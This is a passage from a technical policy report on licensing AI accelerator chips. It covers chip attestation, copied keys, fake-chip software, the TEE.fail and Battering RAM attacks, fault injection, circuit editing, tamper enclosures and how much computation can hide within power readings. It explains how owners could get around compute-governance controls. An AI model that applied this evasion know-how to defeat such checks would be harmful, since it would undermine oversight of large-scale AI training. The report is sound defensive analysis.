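The list has no entry for the amount of work done or the last license used. A licensing scheme would need both, signed together with the nonce so that an owner couldn't resubmit last month's figures. Even then, the signature would show only that the chip reported a certain count. If someone had tampered with the meter, the chip would still sign the wrong count.

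A manufacturer can revoke a certificate if it learns that someone has stolen the key. Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes an online service that gives the current status of any device identity certificate. An isolated site can't reach that service, but Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia also supports checks against a local table, which the site would have to keep up to date.

After revoking a chip, the authorizer can only decline to issue it more licenses, and the chip keeps working until it uses up any it has already loaded. Revocation also does nothing about a theft that nobody has noticed.

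### Three ways to fake an identity

An owner could copy a chip's key, write software that imitates a chip, or use a genuine chip to answer identity checks for another machine. These frauds require different defenses.

| Fraud | What the owner could gain | Most useful defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Copied identity | Extra licenses in challenge mode; false location reports | A key that is hard to extract; a registry that spots duplicates |
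| Software posing as a chip | False usage reports; cover for chips that have left the site | Certificates; timing tests |
| Genuine chip answering for another machine | Hidden chips that appear to follow the rules | Requests to a named chip; a link between the chip and its host; inspection |

#### Copied identities

Fresh nonces prevent an owner from replaying an old answer, but they don't help once the owner has copied the key, because any chip with a copy can sign a new nonce. O'Gara and colleagues describe an owner who reads the key from one chip and loads it onto another. The second chip could then answer location checks while the first worked in a forbidden country.

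With stored licenses, a copied key doesn't let the owner run extra computation, because each chip compares the license with its own permanent ID. In challenge mode, however, several chips could use the copied key to submit their nonces as chip 4471.

The authorizer could look for unusually frequent license requests. At two billion cycles a second, one chip can use only about 63 licenses of 10^15 cycles in a year. If chip 4471 requested 126, either two chips were sharing its identity or it had lost many licenses to power cuts. Signed usage reports couldn't show which, because someone with a copied key could sign those too, so someone would have to inspect the hardware in person.

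If the key is in a separate component, an owner might be able to transfer the identity without extracting the key, by moving that component to another circuit board. O'Gara and colleagues suggest pairing components so that each checks the other's identifier and does not work in a new combination. A simpler solution for new chips is to put the key on the same piece of silicon as the meter and the accelerator.

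#### Software posing as a chip

Software needs a certified key to pass the signature check, but with a stolen one it can report any firmware version and any amount of work. An owner who had sold 1,000 licensed chips to a smuggler could run such software with their keys, and the authorizer would still get a plausible report for each chip.

But the software can't do an accelerator's work as fast as the real chip, and timing tests rely on this. Monfared and colleagues propose sending a chip random matrices to multiply and timing the answer. An ordinary processor would be far too slow. Another of their tests measures access time to check that data is in the accelerator's own memory, since fetching it from elsewhere takes longer.

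The test has to be long enough to stand out from network delays. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices takes an H100 about 1.1 milliseconds at its 16-bit peak, and a message can easily take longer than that to cross the internet. A one-second test would need about 900 such multiplications, each depending on the previous result so that the owner couldn't divide them among several chips.

Monfared and colleagues suggest that the verifier check random combinations of rows and columns instead of repeating all this arithmetic. For instance, to check that A × B = C, the verifier can choose a random vector r and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. For n × n matrices, this takes about 6n² operations instead of 2n³, or about 2,700 times fewer in this example.

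A timing test shows that some accelerator did the work, but not which one. An owner could pair a stolen key with a different chip and pass the test. Testing many chips at once would make this more expensive. If 10,000 claimed chips all had to run a one-second test at the same time, an owner with only 1,000 real ones would need about ten seconds to finish. Monfared and colleagues regard their measurements as indicators of use rather than proof, which seems right.

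#### One chip answering for another

An owner can also cheat without stealing a key. If a server with unlicensed chips is asked to show that it has a genuine accelerator, it could forward the request to a licensed chip in another building and return that chip's answer. The answer would have a fresh nonce and a valid signature.

This works if the verifier asks only whether a genuine chip is present. If the request names chip 4472, chip 4471 can't answer it because it has a different key. A valid answer from chip 4472 still doesn't show which machine the chip is in or whether the work in question is running on that chip.

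A recent draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, covers a combined attestation for an Intel-based virtual machine and one or more Nvidia chips in Microsoft's Azure cloud, which aims to verify that they are cryptographically bound together. Intel (2026) already offers a service that attests both in one procedure. Combined attestation makes it harder to pass off an answer from another chip, provided the key on the host processor is safe.

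### The chip registry and physical inspection

A registry would list every chip's ID, public key, owner and probably location. O'Gara and colleagues propose using one to check attestations against ownership records. Checking the registry would also expose a fake chip with a stolen factory certificate, since no production record would match it. For this to work, the registry's entries must come from the production line, before any owner has the chip.

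Inspectors could then check that the listed chips exist. An inspector could connect a chip to a computer they had brought and have the chip sign a nonce, with no network connection so that no other machine could sign in its place. The test would interrupt the owner's work, so inspectors would probably test only a sample. If 100 of a site's 10,000 chips were missing, a random sample of 300 would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time.

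Sampling the registry can't reveal chips that were never on it. If an owner has unregistered accelerators in another building, every registered chip could pass inspection while the others did the forbidden work. Inspectors would have to search for the unregistered chips separately. This is less of a problem for chips that stop working without a license, but older chips and chips from manufacturers outside the scheme would keep running.

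### Attacks on attestation keys

Trusted execution environments, such as Intel's SGX, are protected areas of a processor. Attestation lets a remote customer confirm that a program is running in one. Attacks on these environments published in 2025 showed how easily someone with physical access can defeat widely used attestation systems.

The attack with the clearest implications for licensing is TEE.fail, which The Hacker News (2025) reported in October. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe taking attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers with Intel's highest trust status. Their equipment cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put a comparable setup at around $170,000. With a stolen key, they could sign false attestations for any machine.

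The attack also undermined Nvidia's protections, although the researchers took the keys from the host processors, not from Nvidia's chips. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that Nvidia's system depends on the protections of an Intel or AMD processor. Chuang and colleagues ran work on an unprotected GPU and still passed Nvidia's attestation. They could also present an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, so borrowed answers are a practical problem.

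In an even cheaper attack, Battering RAM, researchers at KU Leuven extracted sensitive data from protected cloud servers with a device that cost less than 50 euros. The attack required only limited access to a server's motherboard.

The manufacturers don't plan to fix these weaknesses in existing products. Intel repeated in its announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope, meaning it doesn't design its products to resist them. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue mitigations for TEE.fail. Intel also told the researchers that an update couldn't change how its current processors encrypt memory.

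That position is reasonable for cloud computing, where the customer chooses a provider and trusts it to guard the building. It is a serious problem for licensing because the authorizer wants to check the person who has access to the building. An authorizer therefore shouldn't base usage reports on the host processor's attestation unless someone independent controls access to the machines.

The attacks show why each chip should have to identify itself with its own key, though they don't show that a key inside an accelerator would be equally easy to steal. In the TEE.fail attack, an attacker could use one stolen key to vouch for any number of machines. Rohlf argues that defeating the controls could cost much more if an attacker had to extract a unique PUF key from every chip. A registry would enforce this by accepting only the key recorded for each chip. The attacker could reuse the equipment,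 so the extra cost would be mostly labor and damaged chips.

Chuang and colleagues report that several operators of blockchain systems are responding to TEE.fail by adding checks that a processor is in a secure cloud facility, or lists of individual processors known to be in safe places. A licensing scheme would need both proof of what software a machine is running and evidence of who physically controls it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay on an Ethereum research forum, argues that people often confuse the two.

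### What a thief could do with a device key

None of these attacks would let an owner forge a license in Petrie's main off-switch design, because the chip stores only the authorizer's public key. The owner would have to replace that key or bypass the check, which means altering the chip.

Some of his alternative blocks contain a secret key because they use symmetric cryptography, in which the same key creates and checks licenses. Anyone who read the key could write licenses for every block that shares it, so he recommends giving each block a different key.

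A chip that only enforces licenses doesn't need a secret device key, but a chip that reports its usage does, because it has to sign the reports. If everything on the chip were public, the owner could copy it to another computer and produce identical reports.

The damage from a stolen device key is therefore limited. The chip still stops when its allowance reaches zero. But the owner could falsely report that the chip had used its earlier licenses and request more to stockpile. The authorizer could limit this by issuing each chip at most one license of 10^15 cycles every 5.8 days. A false report could then hide idle time, but it couldn't get the owner more licenses than a fully busy chip would use.

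## Protecting the meter against electrical and physical tampering

An owner with valid licenses and a chip whose identity nobody has copied can still run uncounted computation by interfering with the meter. As with attestation, the likely attacker is the owner, who may have the chip for years without supervision. The strength of protection needed depends on who the owner is.

### Who might attack the meter

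A commercial operator wants to avoid the cost or limits of licenses but has a lot to lose if caught. Ansari expects such companies to look for flaws in the firmware or the license check rather than alter hardware. Petrie and Aarne add that a company would probably involve only a few trusted employees, because others might report the scheme. But larger conspiracies do happen. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, dozens of employees worked on changes that let cars pass tests they should have failed.

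Petrie's off-switch design is mainly meant to stop a secret project with about $1 billion and a lot of hardware expertise from unlocking 10,000 chips. That budget allows $100,000 per chip, which is probably more than each chip costs, so money may not be the main obstacle. The project would also have to find specialists and equipment, keep them secret, and accept that some chips will break. Success would give it considerable computing power, since 10,000 H100s at full speed could perform 10^26 operations in about four months.

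A state may attack its own chips openly, perhaps after leaving a treaty. Petrie and Aarne imagine thousands of technical experts working on such an attack. The state may also have helped to design or manufacture the chips. Ansari considers a backdoor added at that stage a more serious threat than attacks on finished chips, because it would reach every chip in a production run. To find such backdoors, Petrie proposes taking apart and photographing a random sample of chips, but O'Gara and colleagues warn that hidden changes are getting harder to find as chips become more complex.

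### Why one laboratory success isn't enough

A spy who wants to steal a model may need to break into only one chip. An owner who wants to train a large model without licenses needs thousands. The cost of unlocking them is roughly

total cost = F + N × c / s

where F is the one-time cost of developing the attack, N is the number of unlocked chips the owner needs, c is the cost of each attempt, including a chip that may be ruined, and s is the share of attempts that succeed.

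Suppose an attack costs $50 million to develop and $40,000 per attempt. Unlocking 10,000 chips would cost about $494 million if 90% of attempts succeed and $850 million if half do. A defense that makes an attack unreliable is therefore useful even if a laboratory can still demonstrate the attack. If the owner instead finds a software flaw that works on every chip, the cost per attempt is close to zero and the total stays near $50 million.

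Physical modification can also become routine. O'Gara and colleagues mention reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centers. The conversions involved rearranging components, which is much easier than altering circuits inside a chip, but they suggest that a meter on the circuit board would be vulnerable.

### How long Nvidia's mining limiter lasted

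Nvidia's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining shows how quickly a software attack can spread. The first version came with the RTX 3060 graphics card in February. According to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*, Nvidia told reporters that the limiter was "not just a driver thing" and relied on a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware. The limiter held until mid-March, when Nvidia released the faulty driver that Smith reported on.

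Nvidia extended the limits to more cards in May 2021. By August, a mining program called NBMiner could recover about 70% of full speed, according to *NiceHash officially cracks NVIDIA LHR limiter on Windows Linux platforms*. The software company NiceHash announced a full bypass on May 7, 2022, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022).

In an independent test reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*, the bypass raised an RTX 3080 Ti's mining rate from 77 million calculations per second to between 108 and 110 million. The third version of the limiter, used in two newer models, still worked. Less than two weeks later, Harmer (2022) reported in *NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined* that all three versions had been at least partly bypassed.

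The longest-lasting version therefore resisted bypass fully for about three months and partly for a year. The bypasses in these reports were all software, so any owner could download one once it existed. The reward was also small. Tom's Hardware estimated that mining on the 3080 Ti earned around $3.50 a day, far less than a developer might gain from thousands of unlicensed data-center chips.

A license meter is simpler than the limiter and can run entirely in the chip's firmware and circuits, but the precedent is still discouraging for a control that has to last. O'Gara and colleagues assume an AI chip is in service for about three years, so a meter that resisted tampering for one year would cover only a third of that time. They suggest varying the design and fixing known flaws in each new generation, which would force attackers to start again but wouldn't protect chips already sold.

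### Weak points in the meter

#### The signal into the counter

A counter can work correctly and still give the wrong total if someone interferes with the signal it receives. Petrie considers this difficult to prevent in general. His main defense is to compare readings from redundant meters.

Readings used to check each other need to come from different sources. Two counters driven by the same clock would still match if someone slowed that clock, so the chip needs to compare the count against a separate clock or a different quantity, such as memory traffic.

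The rule for combining readings also affects how many counters an attacker must alter to be undercharged. Suppose three counters should each show 100 units of work, but an attacker has made one show 60. If the chip charges for the average, the owner pays for about 87 units. If it charges for the middle reading, the owner pays for all 100, but would pay for only 60 after altering a second counter to 60 as well. Charging for the highest reading is safest for the authorizer because the attacker must alter all three. However, if a faulty counter runs too fast, the chip would overcharge an honest owner.

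Real clocks also drift, so the chip has to tolerate small differences. A tolerance of 1% would let an owner hide about 1% of the work, which hardly matters. For larger differences, Petrie's penalty is to cancel the rest of the license, which is severe on the license's first day but almost nothing in its last hour. A fixed deduction that carries over to the next license would deter tampering more consistently.

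The best place for the counters and their connections is on the same piece of silicon as the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne note that signals are much harder to alter inside a chip than between components, where an attacker can reach the wiring.

#### The comparison with the allowance

The chip regularly checks whether any allowance remains. Fault injection attacks, which briefly disturb a chip with an abnormal voltage or a laser, can make this check return the wrong result without permanently changing the chip.

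Repeating the check helps because such faults are unreliable. If a fault has a 10% chance of defeating one check, it has a 0.1% chance of defeating three, provided the results are independent. They won't be independent if one disturbance affects all three, so the checks should run at different times or in separate circuits. Petrie also recommends randomizing their timing to make it harder to disturb them all.

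Repetition isn't enough if an attacker can fail without penalty. An attacker with a 0.1% chance of success per try has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries. Petrie therefore proposes glitch detectors, small circuits that sense the disturbance and reset the allowance to zero, so that the owner would lose licensed work with each detected attempt. The detectors would have to avoid being triggered by the normal electrical noise of a chip that draws hundreds of watts, and O'Gara and colleagues say that existing protections have not been extensively tested on such chips.

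Ansari doubts that glitch detectors and protection against power analysis (working out secrets from a chip's electricity use) would fit in Petrie's security blocks, which have about 40,000 transistors each. But even if the protections tripled the size of each block, 10,000 blocks would take up only 1.5% of an H100's transistors. Petrie's main design also needs less protection than Ansari suggests, because checking a signature with a public key involves no secret. The extra design work and power use may be a bigger problem than the space.

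#### The halt

A correct count does not enforce the license if the chip keeps running when the allowance reaches zero. An attacker might block the stop signal or use circuit editing, which changes the connections inside a finished chip. The usual tool is a focused ion beam, which can remove or deposit tiny amounts of material.

Petrie points out that the smallest features on advanced AI chips are too small for the most common of these machines to resolve. This protection may weaken over time. O'Gara and colleagues report that the machines are getting cheaper, and chipmakers need similar tools to examine their own faulty products.

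Ansari argues that editing thousands of chips one at a time would be economically implausible even for a state. That may be right, but it depends on how long each chip takes. Petrie and Aarne say the cost per device is hard to estimate. If each edit took one machine a day, 100 machines could edit 10,000 chips once each in 100 days. If every chip needed ten edits, they would take almost three years.

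The halt should therefore not depend on a single connection. Petrie suggests duplicating the allowance counter and placing the security circuits beside the circuits they control, so that an attempted edit might ruin the chip. His security blocks apply this approach most fully, since an attacker would need to make thousands of precise edits to each chip.

#### The signature check at startup

In a firmware-based design, the signature check at startup is probably the most valuable target. An attacker who gets the chip to accept altered firmware can remove the meter, the comparison and the halt together. According to Petrie and Aarne, the most common physical attack on secure boot uses a voltage fault to make this check pass when it should fail. They also cite a low-cost laser attack on the RP2350, a Raspberry Pi microcontroller. That chip is far simpler than an AI accelerator, so this doesn't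 show how hard it would be to attack an H100.

Repeated checks, glitch detectors and on-die placement are useful here too. Nvidia's product brief for one version of the H100, which Petrie quotes, describes a device called the CEC that checks the firmware before letting the GPU start. If the CEC has to send its decision across the circuit board, an attacker may be able to interfere with it, unless the GPU repeats the check internally.

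A fault induced at startup lasts only until the chip restarts, whereas a change to the circuit is permanent. An owner relying on startup faults would have to repeat the attack on every chip after every restart, which makes it less attractive for a large cluster unless the process is reliable and automatic.

### Enclosures

An enclosure makes physical attacks harder by keeping tools away from the chip. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that someone has opened it, while a tamper-responsive one detects the intrusion and disables the device.

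Tamper-evident enclosures can be fairly simple. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing seals and round-the-clock cameras from nuclear monitoring, and data centers usually have cameras already. Skilled attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be hard to do this undetected to a large share of a data center's accelerators.

Tamper-responsive enclosures need sensors, such as a mesh of fine conductors in the walls whose electrical properties change if it is broken. Another design fills the enclosure with radio waves and detects changes in how they reflect, although the prototype that Petrie and Aarne describe has been tested only with metal probes. Other sensors could detect lasers, radiation, abnormal voltages or sudden temperature changes.

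Once the sensors detect an intrusion, the enclosure has to respond before the attacker reaches the meter. Deleting the device key would stop the chip from signing false usage reports, but the accelerator can still do arithmetic without that key. To enforce a license, the response has to destroy something the accelerator needs to compute. Petrie and Aarne's options include a charged capacitor that overloads critical circuits, antifuses throughout the chip, and a thin layer of nanothermite, which releases intense heat when ignited. The capacitor is the easiest to add to existing designs because it doesn't require changes to the main chip.

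Another approach is to encrypt the chip's firmware with the key from a PUF built into the enclosure, which protects the chip even with the power off. However, an attacker who obtained one unencrypted copy of the firmware, perhaps from an employee of the manufacturer, might be able to use it on every chip.

#### Power, heat and repair

Active sensors need electricity even during shipping and storage, so the enclosure needs a battery. If a flat battery turned the sensors off, an attacker could wait for it to run down. If it triggered destruction, an honest owner could lose a chip through poor maintenance. O'Gara and colleagues suggest layering the batteries, so that a smaller inner one gives the owner time to replace the larger outer one.

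Heat is a bigger problem for AI chips than it was for earlier secure devices. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. A barrier between the chip and its cooling plate would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. An enclosure around both must let air or liquid pass through. Petrie and Aarne propose metal foam that lets air in but blocks any straight path for a tool. For liquid cooling, a sealed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

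Repairs also conflict with the aim of never opening the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne note that Meta's Llama 3 training run, on 16,000 H100s, had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. Not every such problem requires someone to touch the chip, but many clusters need regular maintenance.

A larger enclosure is easier to fit around standard equipment but makes repairs more disruptive. If each accelerator had a 5% chance of failing in a year, a sealed rack of 72 would have about a 97% chance of at least one failure. The manufacturer could include spares, which works better when all the chips connect through central switches than when each connects to its neighbors. A larger enclosure also gives an attacker access to more chips with each successful attack. An attacker would need 10,000 successful attacks to get into 10,000 separately enclosed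 chips, but only 139 if each enclosure held a rack of 72.

False alarms could be very expensive. If each chip had one false alarm every 1,000 years on average, a cluster of 100,000 chips would still have about two a week. Losing a key would interrupt the work, and a destructive response would ruin the hardware. An irreversible response therefore needs sensors that very rarely raise false alarms.

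| | Tamper-evident | Tamper-responsive |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An inspector or camera finds signs of opening | Sensors detect an intrusion |
| Inspection | Regular access to the chips, or reliable video | Not needed for the response itself; useful for finding failures |
| Power | Usually none | Continuous, with a battery |
| Heat | Easier, because a seal need not cover the cooling path | Harder, because openings for cooling need protection |
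| Repair | Possible if an inspector supervises and reseals | Difficult without an authorized way to open it |

#### The record of the most secure devices

The best evidence for tamper-responsive enclosures comes from FIPS 140, a US government standard for devices that protect cryptographic keys. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices on sale with its highest rating, Level 4, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them. Researchers did extract a key from an older IBM device, the 4758, but they exploited its software rather than opening the enclosure.

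This record is encouraging but limited. The manufacturers publish little about how the protections work, and a government that defeated one would have good reason to keep it secret. These devices also produce far less heat than an AI accelerator. Petrie and Aarne conclude that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though nobody outside those states knows what it would cost to do so repeatedly. O'Gara and colleagues propose a similar standard for AI hardware, with extra requirements for high-performance chips.

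### When inspection is enough

Ansari argues that chips don't need to be impossible to alter. Ansari's approach follows that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for evidence that a country has diverted nuclear material. A country that altered its chips would similarly risk leaving marks that inspectors could find. That risk may be enough to deter a government that wants to stay in a treaty and keep its reputation.

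Inspectors can look for altered chips by sampling, as they would for missing ones, but altered chips are harder to recognize. To have a 95% chance of catching an owner who has altered 100 chips out of 10,000, inspectors need to sample about 300 chips if they recognize every altered chip they examine, or about 600 if they overlook half of them. They also need a strict rule for missing chips, since an owner could report the altered ones as lost.

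Petrie and Aarne compare this approach to the Biological Weapons Convention, where they say surprise inspections made secret violations harder. The example is awkward because the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons program for years while it was a party to the convention. Nuclear safeguards are a better precedent, since they give inspectors regular access and specific records to check.

Tamper evidence doesn't deter an owner who doesn't mind being caught. A state that has decided to break an agreement can expel the inspectors and open every enclosure, and the broken seals would tell other governments nothing new. Seals also fail on stolen and smuggled chips, because inspectors don't know where those chips are. Disabling them is one of the main purposes of licensing, so a system that relies only on seals would be weakest where governments most want it to work.

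Tamper-responsive enclosures suit these cases better, but states may be reluctant to accept them. Petrie and Aarne warn that a country involved in the design could add a hidden way to sabotage a rival's accelerators. If the enclosure contains a mechanism to destroy the chip, the chip's owner has to trust that nobody else can set it off.

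## Checking the counts against electricity use and other physical signals

An owner who tampers with a license meter still has to power the chip. Every operation uses some energy, and an inspector can measure the electricity supplied with a device clamped around the power cable. The reading doesn't pass through the chip or the owner's software, and inspectors could add these devices to existing data centers.

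Converting energy to operations is the difficult part. Kimpson and colleagues worked out how well this can be done when the owner is trying to cheat, and found that electricity measurements alone put only a weak limit on how much work the owner could hide.

### How much energy an operation uses

They model a chip's power use as

P = r × F + P0

where P is the power in watts, F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation, and P0 is the background power that the chip and its cooling use regardless of how much arithmetic the chip does.

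A chip that performs 200 trillion operations a second at one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) each draws 200 watts for arithmetic. So does a chip that performs 100 trillion operations a second at two picojoules each. The inspector can't tell these cases apart without knowing r, the energy per operation, which varies a lot even on a single chip. Transistors use energy mainly when they switch, so r depends on how much switching an operation needs and how much energy each switch uses.

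| Factor | Why it matters | Most expensive setting compared with the cheapest, on an A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | Longer numbers need more circuitry | 13.5 times |
| Data values | Transistors switch when bits change from one operation to the next | 1.88 times |
| Memory use | Fetching data from more distant memory takes more energy | 1.04 times |
| Voltage | Energy rises with the square of the voltage | About 1.5 times (estimated) |

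Kimpson and colleagues measured the first three effects by multiplying matrices in 60 combinations of format, data and memory use. Energy use ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules per operation, a factor of about 25. Memory use would probably matter more in other programs, because matrix multiplication does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches. The researchers couldn't control the voltage, so they estimated its effect from its typical range of about 10% either way.

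Clock speed affects r only through voltage. At a fixed voltage, doubling the clock speed doubles both the operations and the energy they use, so r stays the same. But chips usually raise the voltage to run faster, so an inspector needs to know the clock speed to know r.

### How much work a power reading can miss

Kimpson and colleagues analyze a scenario in which the owner declares an amount of work and an inspector checks whether the electricity use is consistent with it. The inspector has a perfect, tamper-proof meter, but it gives only the total. The owner controls the programs, data, number formats, clock speeds and idle states. Kimpson and colleagues also assume that the declared work took place, which the inspector would have to confirm some other way.

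The main result is a number called beta (β), the largest amount of hidden work that the reading can't rule out, as a fraction of what the chip could have done in the same period at full speed in the declared format. Beta can be greater than 1 because hidden work might use a faster format.

Energy sets one limit on beta. Since honest work can use a range of energy, the inspector has to accept any total up to the top of that range. If the declared work used less, the difference could have powered something else. This gives

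β_energy = (h × (r_max − r_min) + ΔP0 / F_max) / r_hidden

where h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work takes up, r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, ΔP0 is the uncertainty in background power, F_max is the chip's peak speed in the declared format, and r_hidden is the lowest possible energy per hidden operation.

Hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free:

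β_capacity = γ × (1 − h)

where γ is the peak speed of the hidden format divided by that of the declared one. Beta is the smaller of the two results.

The researchers measured these numbers on an A100. Declared fp16 work used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. Background power ranged from 62.9 to 96.2 watts across 25 measurements, and allowing for 5% sensor error widened that range to a span of 41.2 watts. To find how much energy a hidden operation uses, they added different amounts of extra work to otherwise identical ten-second periods and measured how much the energy rose. Hidden int8 work used at least 0.51 picojoules per operation.

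#### One chip for one day

An A100 running at its fp16 peak could do about 2.7 × 10^19 operations in a day. Suppose the owner declares 42% of that, or 1.13 × 10^19.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the declared work: 1.13 × 10^19 operations × 1.09 picojoules | 12.3 million joules |
| Uncertainty about background power: 41.2 watts × 86,400 seconds | 3.6 million joules |
| Hidden int8 operations this energy could power, at 0.51 picojoules each | 3.1 × 10^19 |
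| Int8 operations that fit in the remaining 58% of the day | 3.1 × 10^19 |
| Beta: 3.1 × 10^19 divided by 2.7 × 10^19 | about 1.16 |

The worst case is when the owner declares 42%, where the two limits meet and the chip could have done nearly four times as much work as declared. Declaring less leaves less spare energy to explain away, while declaring more leaves the chip less free time, with none at 100%.

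The true maximum is probably lower, because the calculation uses Nvidia's published peak speeds and assumes that everything is as favorable to the owner as possible at once, which may not be achievable. With the speeds the researchers measured, the result falls to 0.91.

In a test on a real chip, hidden work equal to 41% of capacity passed the energy check. The declared work used 21.6% of capacity, so the chip did almost three times as much work as declared. A license meter that missed about two thirds of the operations would still have matched the electricity reading.

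### What would narrow the range

An inspector with more information can reduce beta considerably. Each row below keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the inspector knows or assumes | Beta |
|---|---|
| The energy used, and that the declared work ran in its declared format | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work needs, from running it again at a known clock speed and memory use | 0.34 |
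| Hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as a real language-model layer | 0.071 |
| The chip was active throughout, so its background power was never that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

An inspector who reruns the declared work no longer has to allow for the full range of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. The inspector must still allow for a smaller difference, because their chips won't be identical to the owner's. Kimpson and colleagues assume a difference of 0.05 picojoules, which seems reasonable for chips of the same model, since their measurements on three more A100s agreed within 2–3%. If the difference were 0.2 picojoules, as it might be between chips from different manufacturers, beta would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

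This step also requires the clock speed. Without it, the inspector can't correct for voltage, and beta stays at about 1 even after a full rerun. The chip could report its clock speed, the data center could lock it, or an antenna beside the rack might detect it. None of these methods is ready. Relying on the chip's own report would also bring back the problem that the external meter was meant to solve, so the antenna is the most interesting option if it works.

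The drop from 0.34 to 0.071 comes from an assumption about the hidden work. The 0.51 picojoule figure is for multiplying zeros, which does no useful work. When the researchers ran a layer of a real language model in int8, the layer used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. But they tested only two versions of that layer and don't claim that all useful work takes as much energy.

A different assumption is that anyone secretly training a frontier model would use a 16-bit format, because int8 isn't good enough for that. This alone reduces the worst case from 1.16 to 0.66. The assumption is reasonable today but could fail if training methods improve.

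Even with beta at 0.059, a chip could hide the equivalent of about three weeks of full-speed work a year. Most of this value comes from uncertainty about background power. If the inspector could measure background power directly, beta would fall to about 0.03.

These figures are for the A100, and newer chips will have different ones. The researchers used the chip's built-in energy counter rather than an external meter. A meter on the power supply would include losses in power conversion and cooling, which would widen the range. The researchers don't yet have a formula for a data center where thousands of chips share power and cooling.

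### Estimates when nobody is cheating

Power and work are much more closely related when the program is known. In *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, Enskat and Wiesner (2026) tested whether power can be predicted from model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the arithmetic the model needs. They did almost 3,000 training runs on six chips, five from Nvidia and one from AMD, with three families of language models and a range of number formats and batch sizes (the number of text samples a chip processes together).

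A straight line fitted to each chip's results predicted power with an average error of about 10%. With a separate line for each number format and batch size, the error fell to about 1%, close to the variation between repeated runs. The researchers calculated these errors on the same data they used to fit the lines, so predictions for new programs might be worse.

An inspector would need to work in the other direction, from power to utilization, which is less accurate. The A100's average error was 11%, or about 34 watts at its average draw of 307 watts with the largest batches. The fitted line rises by 4.49 watts for each percentage point of utilization, so 34 watts corresponds to about 7.5 points. Actual utilization was 28%, so the estimate of work could easily be off by a quarter.

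Power draw stops tracking the operation count when a chip spends most of its time waiting for memory. With a batch size of one, the A100 drew 189 watts at 0.4% utilization. Going from the smallest to the largest batches increased utilization about 70 times but power only 1.6 times.

Two small experiments estimated operations directly from power. One ran 88 training configurations ten times each on two V100s, Nvidia data-center chips from 2017. The researcher fitted the estimator to two thirds of the configurations and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 200 random splits.

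| Estimator for the V100s | Median error |
|---|---|
| Linear formula using power, memory activity and traffic between the chips | 15.1% |
| Linear formula using power alone | 12.9% |
| Small neural network using all three signals | 10.4% |

In the other experiment, which used a small Nvidia computer called the Jetson Orin Nano, the estimates were off by an average of 4.5% across 21 configurations. But in 59% of the random splits, the estimate for at least one configuration was off by more than 10%.

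These errors look far better than a beta of 1.16, largely because the experiments never varied the number format on either chip, and format has by far the largest effect on energy per operation. All the V100 runs used fp16 and all the Jetson runs used fp32. When the researcher tried to fool the V100 estimator, its median error rose to about 25% with the most effective method, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. The same person designed both the estimator and the attacks, so a determined owner might cause larger errors.

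An authorizer could use estimates from electricity use and other physical signals to find unintentional errors, such as a faulty counter or the errors in utilization formulas that Pedersen and colleagues found at Nvidia. But these estimates aren't strong evidence against someone who has planned how to evade them.

### How accurate built-in power sensors are

Most of these experiments relied on sensors built into the chip's circuit board. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) compared readings from Nvidia's sensors with those from an external meter and tested over 70 GPUs. Nvidia documents an accuracy of ±5 watts, but they found an error of about 5%, or around 30 watts on a chip drawing 700 watts.

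They also found that the sensors on the A100 and H100 measure power only 25% of the time. The A100 updates its reading about every 100 milliseconds, but each reading covers only 25 milliseconds. When they ran the same 325-millisecond program four times on an A100, the sensor gave readings from 80 to 200 watts. Better measurement methods reduced the error in measured energy use by 35% on average.

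A 2023 driver update let users read momentary power instead of only an average, according to *PowerSensor3* (2025), a paper on an open-source power meter. But new values still arrive only about ten times a second.

Gaps of a fraction of a second in sensor readings probably matter little for a weeks-long training run, because the missed periods should average out. Enskat and Wiesner checked two of their chips against external meters and found that the readings rose and fell together almost perfectly under steady loads. However, the error from a sensor that always reads 5% low doesn't average out.

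How much a 5% error matters depends on what else the inspector knows. It matters little if energy per operation could vary by a factor of two. In the most favorable case for the inspector, where beta is 0.059, a 5% error on a chip drawing 400 watts would raise beta to about 0.08.

For licensing, who controls the sensor matters more than its accuracy. An owner may be able to alter a built-in sensor's readings, as with the performance counters. An external meter avoids this, provided the inspector installs it and can detect tampering.

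### Detecting training instead of counting operations

Some physical signals are better at revealing what kind of work a chip is doing than how much it has done. These signals can support a license indirectly, for example by showing that a data center is training a model when its owner says it is only running finished ones.

#### Power for a whole data center

During a large training run, the chips calculate together, which uses a lot of power, and then exchange their results, which uses less. This cycle repeats about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) present a detector that tracks the cycle even if it speeds up or slows down. It needs only one power meter for the whole building, read at least twice a second.

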